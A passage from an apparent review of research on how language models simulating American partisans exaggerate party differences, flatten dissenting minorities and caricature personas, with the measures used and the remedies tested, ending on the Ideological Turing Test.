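A γ of 0 means an accurate guess. For GPT-3.5 on health insurance, γ is (6.90 − 4.90) / 1.80, or 1.11, so the model placed Republicans too far out by slightly more than the distance between the parties. For people's guesses, γ was 0.13. Across the ten questions, γ averaged 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

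One question, on women's rights, inflates the average for people. The real parties differed on it by only 0.27 points, so a guess less than a point too high produced a γ of 3.26. People exaggerate the differences between the parties, but on most of these questions the models exaggerated them much more.

The size of the models' error is less certain. A model asked where "Republicans" stand may reasonably describe the party's politicians, who could be further from the centre than its voters. The survey averages also come from a cumulative file that goes back decades. On women's rights, where 1 means women should have an equal role with men, the average Democrat in that file scored 2.56. GPT-3.5 gave 1.0, which may describe today's Democrats better.

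Whether representativeness causes the exaggeration is a separate question. Jeoung and colleagues tested it with a second formula:

guess = real average + ε × (P − 1).

Here P is how many times more often Republicans choose the two most distinctively Republican answers than Democrats do. For Democrats, the last term is subtracted. Most models had a positive ε, which Jeoung and colleagues interpret as a sign of the heuristic. But P is greater than 1 for any distinctive pair of answers, so ε is positive whenever a model exaggerates, whatever the reason.

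When Republicans rated themselves from liberal to conservative, their most common answer, 6, was also their most distinctive. On defence spending, their most common answer was 4, but their most distinctive was still 6. If models tend towards distinctive answers, they should overshoot more on defence than on ideology, and all four models in this comparison did. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans 2.01 points too high on defence and 0.89 too high on ideology. The heuristic predicts this pattern, though two questions can't establish it.

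### Prompts that warn against stereotypes

People who realise they are relying on this heuristic can often correct themselves, so Jeoung and colleagues tried similar remedies on the models. In one prompt, they explained the heuristic before asking the question, and in another, they asked the model to give reasons. In a third, they showed the model its first answer with an explanation of the heuristic, then asked for a revised answer.

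They measured the effect with a number called κ. If a* is the answer that most distinguishes the model's Republicans from its Democrats, then

P_model(a* | Republican) / P_model(a* | Democrat) = κ × P_real(a* | Republican).

A high κ means that the model relies heavily on an answer that few real members give. GPT-4's average κ on the ANES questions was 115 without a remedy and between 25 and 33 with one, compared with 18 for real respondents. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, did worse when given the explanation, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B barely changed. Jeoung and colleagues conclude that prompts can reduce stereotyping but not eliminate it.

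Even this may be too generous, because κ depends on how many times the model answers. The researchers report running each question 20 times, and they added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero. A model that always places Republicans at 6 and never places Democrats there therefore gets a ratio of 21 to 1. With five runs, the same pattern would give 6 to 1, which is 3.5 times smaller. On four of the ten questions, the explanation reduced GPT-4's κ by exactly this factor, as we would expect if GPT-4's answers had not changed and the researchers had run the remedied prompts only five times. A more direct test would check whether the model's party averages moved closer to the real ones, which κ does not measure.

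### Personas stripped of partisan statements

Exaggeration also depends on what the persona prompt contains. Michailidis and colleagues built detailed personas from respondents to the 2020 ANES, then removed the partisan statements step by step. One persona is a married 32-year-old data analyst in California who likes wine tasting and podcasts, considers herself slightly liberal, and worries about health care and race relations. The prompt also describes her as a strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and journalists, and hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association. The researchers turned feeling thermometer ratings of 90 or more into "love" and ratings of 10 or less into "hate".

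They first removed the love and hate statements from the personas, then also the party identity, and finally the past vote. Even the barest persona kept its ideology (the data analyst was still slightly liberal), main concerns, demographic traits and hobbies. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, and three other small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, gave consistent results.

Before the agents interacted, they answered a questionnaire. With full personas, their thermometer gap was 15 points wider than that of the ANES respondents they represented. This is surprising because the love and hate statements in the prompt came from those respondents' own ratings, which gave the model a rough version of the answer. It may have overshot because "hate" suggests something colder than a rating of 10. When the researchers removed the love and hate statements, the gap matched the survey.

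The agents also judged whether members of each party were intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean. Every simulated Democrat with a full persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans described Democrats the same way. The ANES has no comparable question, so the exact size of this error is unknown, but no real party is unanimous in such judgments. Removing the love and hate statements made no difference, and the judgments softened only when the party identity was also removed.

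Michailidis and colleagues then put 500 agents on a simulated Twitter. At each step an agent read ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. An agent that reposted something also saw the author's short public biography and decided whether to follow them. In the main version, an algorithm chose half of the posts and favoured agents from the other party, so there were plenty of chances to follow them. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, with ten runs per setting.

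To measure segregation, the researchers used the E-I index:

EI = (EL − IL) / (EL + IL),

where EL is the number of links between the parties and IL the number within them. A network with 20 links across party lines and 80 within parties scores −0.6, and a completely segregated one scores −1. Removing partisan statements only from the public biographies hardly changed the network, but removing them from the agents' private personas as well changed it greatly.

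| Statements removed from the persona | Thermometer gap | Ties across party lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points too wide | Almost none |
| Love and hate | About right | Almost none |
| Love, hate and party identity | Too narrow | Near the real rate for Republicans, too few for Democrats |
| Love, hate, party identity and past vote | Too narrow | Near the real rate for Democrats |

The real rates come from two older studies of Twitter. Among American state legislators, 21.5% of links crossed party lines. Among users who followed politicians during the 2012 election, 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. Both groups are probably more partisan than ordinary users, as Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge. If so, ordinary users form even more ties across party lines, and the full personas are further from reality than they appear in the table.

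No version of the persona matched every benchmark. By the time the simulated Democrats formed a realistic number of ties with Republicans, the thermometer gap had already fallen below its real value. Someone could make simulated partisans look realistic by picking the version that matches one benchmark and ignoring the other. For this reason, Michailidis and colleagues use the removals to check how far a conclusion depends on the persona's wording, not to find the correct wording.

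Real partisans have lives outside politics, so the researchers tested whether adding a non-political trait to the personas would reduce polarization. They gave half the agents the sentence "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer". Political polarization stayed the same, however many partisan statements the persona contained. One sentence about a sport is a weak test of a richer personality, and this one also divided the agents in a new way. But the full personas already listed hobbies and favourite television programmes, and the agents still segregated.

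### Positions without their importance

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes partly from turning survey answers into prompts. Respondents give a position on every topic in a survey, even those they hardly ever think about, and their answers often don't show how much they care. The persona prompt then turns each answer into a statement such as "You are a strong Democrat", which the model applies to everything it does. A real strong Democrat might follow a Republican neighbour for pictures of his dog, but nothing in the prompt indicates that politics is irrelevant to that choice.

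The soccer test offers some support for this explanation. As the researchers removed political statements, the agents divided more along soccer lines, possibly because each remaining statement had more influence. But the effect soon levelled off, and soccer never divided the agents as much as politics had. Michailidis and colleagues present salience only as a possible explanation, and they did not vary how important an issue was to a persona. They suggest that personas built from interviews might do better, because people in interviews bring up what matters to them.

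*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger European experiment. It matched 14,000 simulated respondents with real ones from 28 countries and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions. It measured how much variation in the answers the persona's traits accounted for, divided by the variation among real people's answers. The result was 0.19 for the real respondents, 0.47 for those simulated by GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for those simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper calls this over-determination, because the traits determine simulated answers far more than real ones.

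The models relied most on whichever trait was closest in meaning to the question. Similarly, in the American experiment, the love and hate statements affected the thermometer ratings, and the party label affected judgments of party members. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential trait, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. This suggests that deleting the party label from a prompt will not make a simulated partisan neutral, because the model can use a related trait such as ideology instead.

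Over-determination does not by itself make a group more extreme. If every simulated Republican gave the average real Republican's answer, the persona would determine every answer, but the party's average position would still be accurate. Suchecki and Florès found that models could either exaggerate or mute the differences between personas. For American partisans, however, over-determination and exaggerated differences appear together. In Bang and colleagues' tests, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real people's answers, and the simulated parties were too far apart.

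The same models overreact to other text in the prompt. Bang and colleagues gave simulated respondents news stories about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before asking them about federal spending. Such stories shift real people's opinions on the relevant issue by about 0.10 standard deviations, but they shifted those of Qwen3.8's simulated respondents by 0.64 and Gemma 4's by 0.45. A real person weighs a story against everything else they know and care about, while a persona consists of only a few sentences, so adding a story can change its answers a lot.

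### Caricature in free text

Feeling thermometers and numbered scales can't detect exaggeration in a simulated partisan's writing. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) developed a measure of caricature in open-ended text and applied it to GPT-4. They define a caricature as text that exaggerates the features that set a persona apart, at the expense of a meaningful response to the topic. For example, when GPT-4 wrote a nonbinary person's forum comment about reading guitar music, it produced general remarks about inclusion and self-expression beyond the limits of gender, with little about reading music.

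The method compares three sets of texts, with 100 texts in each. To test a conservative's comments on health, Cheng and colleagues would generate:

- comments on health by a conservative person
- comments on health by a "person" with no other description, called the default persona
- comments by a conservative person with no topic given, called the default topic

They first check whether software can tell the conservative's comments on health from those of the unspecified person. If it can't, the text is not a caricature. If it can, they find the words that best separate the two default sets and use them to define a line, with the topic at one end and the persona at the other. The exaggeration score is

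score = (c_both − c_topic) / (c_persona − c_topic),

where each c is the average position of a set of texts along this line. The score is 0 if the conservative writes about health like anyone else and 1 if the comments read like a conservative's comments on nothing in particular.

Conservatives were among the most caricatured of the 15 personas, both in forum comments and in interview answers. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health or finance produced more caricature than specific ones. This suggests that asking a simulated opponent about a particular bill or situation would produce less caricature, because a vague question leaves the model with little to write about except the persona.

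But GPT-4 wrote all three sets of texts, so the score measures only how one kind of model output differs from another. Without human writing for comparison, it can't be used to tell whether real conservatives talk about health the way the model does. If they often bring up personal responsibility, an accurate simulation could look like a caricature. The opposite error is more worrying here. A simulated conservative could take a position on abortion that hardly any conservative holds and still get a low score by staying on the subject. Cheng and colleagues warn that the measure can miss stereotypes. In their example, GPT-4's simulated women received low scores even though they wrote about a new vacuum cleaner when given no topic.

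Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, compared model-written replies with real ones. They selected 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 presidential election and had Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek models reply to the posts those users had answered. The models received either just the user's political leaning or the user's nickname, biography and a sample of past posts. Software then classified each reply as favouring Democrats, favouring Republicans or neutral.

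When given only a user's political leaning, most models wrote replies from across the political spectrum. DeepSeek's replies for Republican-leaning users matched their side about 45% of the time. This rose to 95% when DeepSeek was given the users' past posts, but the replies also became more toxic and overused partisan hashtags and emojis. Simulations of neutral users worsened the most. DeepSeek wrote neutral replies for them 71% of the time when it had only their leaning, but 13% when it had their posts.

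So information about a real person made the simulation more consistent with that person's side but less like the person. This happened on both sides, but more for right-leaning users, which agrees with the high caricature scores of conservatives in GPT-4's writing. Part of the cause may be that Nudo and colleagues drew their users from a collection of election posts, so a model that read a sample would have seen someone who talks about little except politics.

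## Minority positions that disappear inside a simulated party

Partisans often disagree with their own side about something. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) analysed a Pew survey and found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. A simulation can easily leave these people out. In the earlier handgun example, the simulated party had exactly the right average but no members who favoured licences.

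Comparing the full distribution of answers to each question would reveal that mistake, but it would miss a subtler one that appears only when two questions are examined together. Suppose we ask 100 real Republicans and 100 simulated ones whether abortion should be legal in most cases and whether handgun buyers should need a licence. The numbers are invented.

| | Real members | Simulated members |
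|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 12 | 30 |
| Yes to legal abortion only | 18 | 0 |
| Yes to licences only | 18 | 0 |
| No to both | 52 | 70 |

In both columns, 30 people support legal abortion and 30 support licences, so comparing the columns one question at a time would reveal no error. But the 36 people who break with their party on a single issue are missing from the simulation. It instead has 18 extra loyalists and 18 extra people who reject the party line on every issue and are more or less Democrats labelled as Republicans.

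Bang and colleagues found that current models make errors of this kind. Simulated people's opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Opinions within each party also varied too little, with a standard deviation that was 83% to 91% of the human figure for Qwen3.8, 56% to 63% for Gemma 4 and 41% for GPT-6.1-Sol, which they tested on only one survey. When they adjusted the simulated answers so that the share of each party giving each answer matched the real share, the correlations between questions were still wrong.

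### Misportrayal and flattening

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) describe two errors in simulating a group. Flattening makes the group too uniform, and misportrayal makes it resemble an outsider's idea of the group. Either can occur without the other. A simulation of Republicans as Democrats imagine them could include a wide variety of people, none of them portrayed accurately. A flattened simulation could repeat a single view that most Republicans do hold.

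Wang and colleagues used 3,200 participants to study 16 American groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves. Others answered as they thought a member of another group would, such as a White person writing as a Black person. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered in the voice of each group. The researchers counted a model's text as misportrayal if it was closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

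Six measures of closeness gave 24 comparisons per group across the four models. On the question of what life is like for the group in American society, the models' text was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, such as those about immigration and gun regulation, this was true in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision but only 15 of 48 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

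Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which rarely identifies its author's group. A blind person who writes about immigration seldom mentions being blind, so text that mentions blindness is often by sighted people. None of the groups they studied was a political party. The problem may be smaller for parties because many people announce their allegiance when they argue about politics, although a party's opponents also write about it constantly.

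Flattening was more widespread. The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure, for every group. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, such as degrees of liberal or conservative opinion, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. For example, the models' non-binary personas often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

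They also tested a remedy for each error. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" usually brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote, though not all the way, and it helped less for White men and women. Names are of little use for simulating party members, since few names reveal how someone votes. To counter flattening, they raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, yet its answers still varied less than people's on three of the four measures.

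The cause of flattening matters for whether newer models will outgrow it. Wang and colleagues blame the way training rewards a model for producing likely text, and expect the problem to last as long as developers train models this way. Their data are stronger than this argument. The usual training penalty is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If 30% of a party's members write that they are pro-choice, the average penalty for a model that expects this with probability q is

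−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.3. So the penalty rewards a model for keeping the minority at its true size, and a model that sampled from those probabilities would produce pro-choice members 30% of the time.

Post-training is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues compared models built on the same base, Meta's Llama 2, and found that those trained on human feedback followed personas more reliably but expressed a narrower range of views, with up to 58.2% less variety in meaning. Wang and colleagues also suspect that post-training caused the especially strong flattening in GPT models. If this is right, flattening depends partly on choices developers make after pre-training, and it could get worse as models follow instructions more closely.

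### Unusual people and the order of facts

Putting the dissent in the prompt doesn't always work, because models sometimes argue for the stereotypical position anyway. Liu and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-3.5, for statements from personas such as a liberal who supports more military spending, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested position. For political personas with a usual combination of views, 92.5% of statements did, compared with 75.9% for unusual combinations. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 100% to 83.5% with unusual combinations. These models are old, but *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes the same reliance on stereotypes as common in current ones, citing research up to 2025.

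Minorities that the prompt hardly mentions can almost disappear from a simulation. In a simulation of South Korea's 2017 presidential election, the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo received 0.9% of the vote, against 21.4% in reality, while the top two candidates took 98.6% instead of 65.1%. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) attributes this to text written after an election, which describes the losing third candidate as marginal, and to the simulation's sorting of voters into only progressives, moderates and conservatives. But how prominently the prompt featured the third candidate mattered most. Centrist voters are not dissenters within a party, though a simulation could lose pro-choice Republicans in a similar way if nothing in the question hints at them.

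In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had models predict how real participants in a 2021 survey answered 30 policy questions. They conclude that accuracy falls substantially for rarer groups such as Black Republicans, and they reject the hope of some companies and researchers that simulated respondents will be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach.

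The draft's figures, which for these groups come only from GPT-3.5, support a narrower conclusion. The average error was 26.9 points for the 121 Black Republicans and 10.3 points for all 17,673 respondents. But it was 29.0 points for White Republicans, so most of the difference seems to come from party rather than the group's rarity. Opposite errors for the two parties can also cancel out in the overall figure. The simulation did worse for Black Republicans than for White Republicans on another measure, which the draft labels "majority" but doesn't define. It is apparently the share of questions on which the simulation put the group's majority on the correct side, and it was 50% for Black Republicans and 83% for White Republicans. Every model in the draft's comparison by party also had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats, a pattern that Verasight's June test did not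 show.

Shor and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 people in 100 different orders, without changing the wording. Estimated support for each policy varied by 6 to 20 points between the lowest and highest runs, and by at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

Those are extremes, and the standard deviation across runs was only about two points on most questions. Shor and colleagues also don't report how much the estimates varied when the order stayed the same, so ordinary randomness may account for part of the spread. Still, a swing of this size could create or erase a minority of 10% or 15%. Anyone counting dissenters in a simulated party should at least repeat the exercise with the facts in a different order.

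### The respondent coverage gap

To find out whether a simulation leaves out real people, researchers have to compare each person's full set of answers instead of comparing the answers to each question separately. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure for this, the respondent coverage gap, and applied it to the 2024 ANES and the American part of the World Values Survey.

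1. They choose a group of at least 100 real respondents who share certain traits, which can include party and ideology. A model then simulates 100 people with the same traits.
2. Each person, real or simulated, becomes a list of answers to the same 100 questions.
3. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. On an ordered question, the difference is the gap between the answers divided by the length of the scale, so 2 and 4 on a five-point scale are 0.5 apart. On an unordered question it is 0 for the same answer and 1 for different ones. Questions that either person skipped don't count.
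4. For each real person, they find the nearest simulated person and record the distance.
5. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, the value that 95% of real people fall below. A high value means that some real people have no close counterpart in the simulation.
6. They divide it by the same quantity for real people alone, measured from each real person to the nearest other real person.

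In symbols, with H for the humans and G for the generated respondents,

coverage gap = d₉₅(H → G) / d₉₅(H → H).

If 95% of the real people have another real person within 0.20 of them but a simulated person only within 0.27, the gap is 0.27 divided by 0.20, or 1.35. The division is necessary because even real people differ a lot over 100 questions, so a simulated person shouldn't be expected to match one exactly. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the simulated group with a second sample of real people, the gap was 1.00, as it should be.

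The 95th percentile makes the measure sensitive to unusual people. In the invented party above, many real people would give the same two answers as a pro-choice Republican who opposes licences, but the nearest simulated member would differ on one of them.

One study compared six language models with simple statistical methods. One of these methods chooses each answer separately and at random, in proportion to the real group's answers. If 30% of a group is pro-choice and 30% wants licences, each artificial person has a 30% chance of holding the first view and a separate 30% chance of holding the second. On average, the method reproduces the group's answer shares for every question, but it ignores how certain opinions tend to go together.

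A Gaussian copula adds the missing information about how answers to different questions are related. It places each person's answer to a question on a bell curve according to its rank, then measures how strongly the positions on every pair of questions are correlated. To create an artificial person, it draws 100 numbers from bell curves with the same correlations and converts each number back into an answer, keeping the share of people who give each answer correct. An artificial person with a high number on abortion will therefore tend to have high numbers on related questions. The copula includes only relationships between pairs of questions, so it can miss more complicated patterns.

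The results below are averages over 603 groups in the ANES. Many are not defined by party, so the figures describe how well models cover Americans with given traits, and only partly how well they cover partisans.

| | Coverage gap | Gap after correcting answer shares | Reverse gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.09 | – | 0.98 |
| Independent draws | 1.25 | – | 1.08 |
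| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.33 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.35 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.17 |

All six models covered real people less well than independent draws did, but the comparison was uneven. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical methods to the same groups the methods were scored on, whereas the language models had seen none of those people's answers. The researchers describe the statistical results as reference points, not direct competitors.

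They also refitted the statistical methods to 100 other people from the same group, using the 196 groups large enough for this. Independent draws then scored 1.27, the copula 1.11, and the models between 1.27 (Llama) and 1.35. The statistical methods still had the answers of 100 real people to learn from, so the fairest comparison is with the second human sample, and every model fell well short of that. Part of the shortfall arises because real people skipped more questions than simulated people did, but allowing for this lowered the models' gaps by only 0.03 to 0.05.

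The last column of the table gives the distance in the opposite direction, from each simulated person to the nearest real one. When this distance is below 1 and the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated people cluster around typical members and leave the others out. Llama, Gemma and Gemini show this pattern, which Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction. The other three models instead produce some people whose combinations of answers are unlike anyone's in the survey.

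Looking only at typical people makes contraction hard to notice. When Kumagae and Kaneko used the median instead of the 95th percentile, Llama and Gemini covered the ANES respondents better than independent draws did (1.28 and 1.29, against 1.35). Those models simulate the middle of a group fairly well and fail mostly on the people at its edges.

### Stronger models and corrected answers

The six models are small or cheap ones, so Kumagae and Kaneko repeated the test with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a subset of the groups. On the ANES, the coverage gap fell from 1.39 to 1.26 with the larger GPT model and from 1.36 to 1.25 with the larger Gemini model. Both gaps were slightly below that of independent draws (1.27) but far above the copula's (1.09). On the World Values Survey, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than its smaller version. The larger models' simulated people also varied less.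 GPT-5.4's reverse gap on the ANES was 0.84, against 1.19 for the small version, because its simulated people were no longer strange but too close to ordinary ones. Having GPT-5.4 nano reason before answering had a similar, milder effect.

In the main test, each prompt included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. Including all of them also reduced the gap for every model on both surveys, and brought Llama down to 1.16 on the ANES, clearly better than independent draws. Simulating more people helped less than one might expect. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at this scale still had gaps of about 1.15 to 1.17 on the ANES. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that reaching 1 would take at least 250,000.

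Calibration, which changes just enough of the simulated answers to make the shares for each question match the real group's, reduced the gap to between 1.18 and 1.23. All six models then did better than independent draws. Since both methods now had the same answer shares, the improvement must come from how the models combine answers within each simulated person. The models have evidently picked up some of the real connections between opinions, though a copula fitted to the survey reproduces them better.

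Calibration requires knowing what share of the real group gave each answer, so it is little use for new events. Further training on survey answers has the same limitation. Calibration also changes only survey answers, not what a simulated opponent says in conversation. The coverage gap does not measure people's reasons, so a pro-choice Republican could count as covered by a simulated one who gives the same answers for quite different reasons.

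### Twins that fall back on demographics

If a short persona leaves out what makes someone unusual, a much longer one might restore it. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Twin-2K-500 twins, each of which draws on one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared 164 of their responses with their twins' responses. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

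| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics, party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even random answers score well. The 500 answers barely raised it. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who score high on a question also score high. But the correlation was still weak at 0.20, and it was lower than average on political questions. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but neither improved on GPT-4.1.

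Part of the difficulty is that people are hard to predict by any method. A standard statistical model that learned from the same 500 answers, plus up to 650 people's responses to the new question, never reached a correlation of 0.29. The twins, which need no responses to the new question, did as well as that model did with about 180 people's responses. That makes them quite useful, though not good copies of individuals.

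Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins differ too little from one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.252).

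The second is stereotyping. The twins were closer still, at 0.132, to versions built from demographics, party and ideology alone. A twin of a pro-choice Republican might therefore answer much like a generic Republican of the same age, income and religion, even with 500 answers about the real person in its prompt. These distances overstate the problem somewhat, because two outputs of the same model tend to agree with each other more than with a person, whose answers are affected by mood and mistakes. The two kinds of twin were also almost equally accurate, which is better evidence of stereotyping.

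The third distortion, representation bias, means that a twin's accuracy depends on whom it simulates. Twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views than for those further left or right, and more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. The political gap is a problem for anyone simulating opponents, because people tend to want an explanation of the views furthest from their own.

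The fourth is ideological bias. Compared with the people they represented, twins were more supportive of government regulation of fees and surcharges, more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, and more likely to think that people are fair and trustworthy. They also viewed people who donate to both parties more favourably. These differences are between overall averages, so they don't show which party's twins were less accurate. But a shift toward regulation and taxes would presumably misrepresent small-government conservatives more than most Democrats.

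The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to reason more carefully than people. A simulated voter with this flaw will know how a policy works and weigh its drawbacks, while the real voter may have a firm opinion based on a misunderstanding of it.

Other kinds of personal information may work better. A later revision of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested for the same five distortions in simulations built from surveys, interviews or both. Most of the distortions shrank but did not disappear. Simulations that used both sources agreed with the real person more often than they agreed with a prediction from demographics, and their accuracy varied less by education, income and ideology than that of simulations based on demographics alone. Hyper-rationality decreased only in the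 prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other.

### Giving simulated partisans stable disagreements

A simpler approach is to push the model toward more variety. Bang and colleagues told models that real people often hold mixed views, raised the temperature, or added life stories to the personas. The correlations between issues fell, but mainly because each simulated person answered more randomly. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart mostly gave the same answers, while Qwen3.8's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent with these remedies. A Republican persona might be pro-choice in one interview and pro-life in the next, so the simulated party would have the right number of dissenters but no persona who dissented consistently. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, the improvement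 in the correlations disappeared.

Their alternative, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives each simulated person lasting disagreements with their own side. It first randomly assigns the person a level of political engagement (high for 25%, middling for 35% and low for 40%) and the importance they attach to six values, such as tradition and security. Then, in each policy area, it can randomly make the person more liberal or more conservative than others who share their general politics. Highly engaged people follow their side in every area, those with middling engagement in about half, and those with low engagement in about a fifth.

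Bang and colleagues then sharpen each person's answers by raising every probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescaling, which turns a 60–40 preference into roughly 94–6. They then adjust the answers to match each party's real shares. On one survey with Qwen3.8, this produced simulated people about as consistent as real ones, with an error in the correlations of 1.68. Other personas had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 when sharpened to similar consistency, and two samples of real people differed by 1.10. At equal consistency, their method had the lowest error on all three surveys with both open models, but it helped GPT-6.1-Sol only partly.

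The method needs a real poll for the party shares, and it randomly assigns which simulated Republicans dissent and on which issues. In a real party, a member's religion or experience of pregnancy presumably influences whether they are pro-choice, and would come up if they were asked why.

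## The Ideological Turing Test, from people to Claude

Survey comparisons reveal little about whether real partisans would accept a simulated partisan's reasons, which partisans themselves are best placed to judge. In an Ideological Turing Test, someone argues for a view they do not hold, and judges, ideally people who do hold it, try to tell the argument from one made by a real supporter. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test for human debaters. Psychologists have since run versions of it with members of the public, and Anthropic has made passing it a goal for its chatbot, Claude.

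### Caplan's challenge to Krugman

The Ideological Turing Test began as a reply to the economist Paul Krugman, who had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, wrote on Econlib (2011) that there was no need to speculate, because the claim could be tested. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. Caplan's version replaces the machine with an ideological opponent.

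Caplan proposed to enter a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. If the voters guessed at random, an impostor would receive about a sixth of the votes.

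Caplan regards the ability to pass the test as a sign of objectivity. He also makes the bolder claim that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely if nearly everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing, as he believes happens with free trade. This claim is doubtful, since people who take the trouble to learn a position well may already have found it attractive. Even if it is wrong, the test can still measure understanding.

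Two comments under the post anticipated later difficulties. One reader suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives, so the choice of judges matters. Another objected that people can repeat an opponent's argument without understanding the premises that make it convincing.

A libertarian blogger soon tried the test in public. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) reports that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. His readers knew in advance that he was a libertarian, so they were looking for mistakes. He also thought he had used too little aggressive rhetoric, a flaw in style that was possible even if every argument was right.

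### Democrats and Republicans as each other

Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran a much larger version of the test with American partisans. They collected the data in 2019, before chatbots could write the answers, and published the results in Experimental History as *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*.

The researchers recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned each to complete either "I'm a REPUBLICAN because…" or "I'm a DEMOCRAT because…" in at least 100 words, so about half described their own party and half pretended. Participants all knew that other people would judge their sincerity, and they earned a bonus if they convinced a majority. The researchers then showed 746 other partisans 16 statements each, a mix of real and fake ones from both parties, and paid them up to $4 for correctly guessing which were real.

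Both parties passed the test. Democratic readers did no better than chance at telling real Democrats from Republicans pretending to be Democrats, and Republican readers were equally unable to spot Democrats pretending to be Republicans.

The researchers measured accuracy with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general habit of trusting or distrusting:

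d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The measure d′ = z(H) − z(F) shows how well readers tell real statements from fakes. H is the share of real statements that they call real, F is the share of fakes that they call real, and z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. If readers accept 70% of real statements and 50% of fakes, d′ is about 0.52. If they accept the same share of both, whether high or low, d′ is 0. The readers' d′ was close to 0, and they called statements real too often. Democrats were more suspicious of statements from supposed Republicans than of those from supposed Democrats, whether or not the statements were fake, while Republicans trusted the two groups equally.

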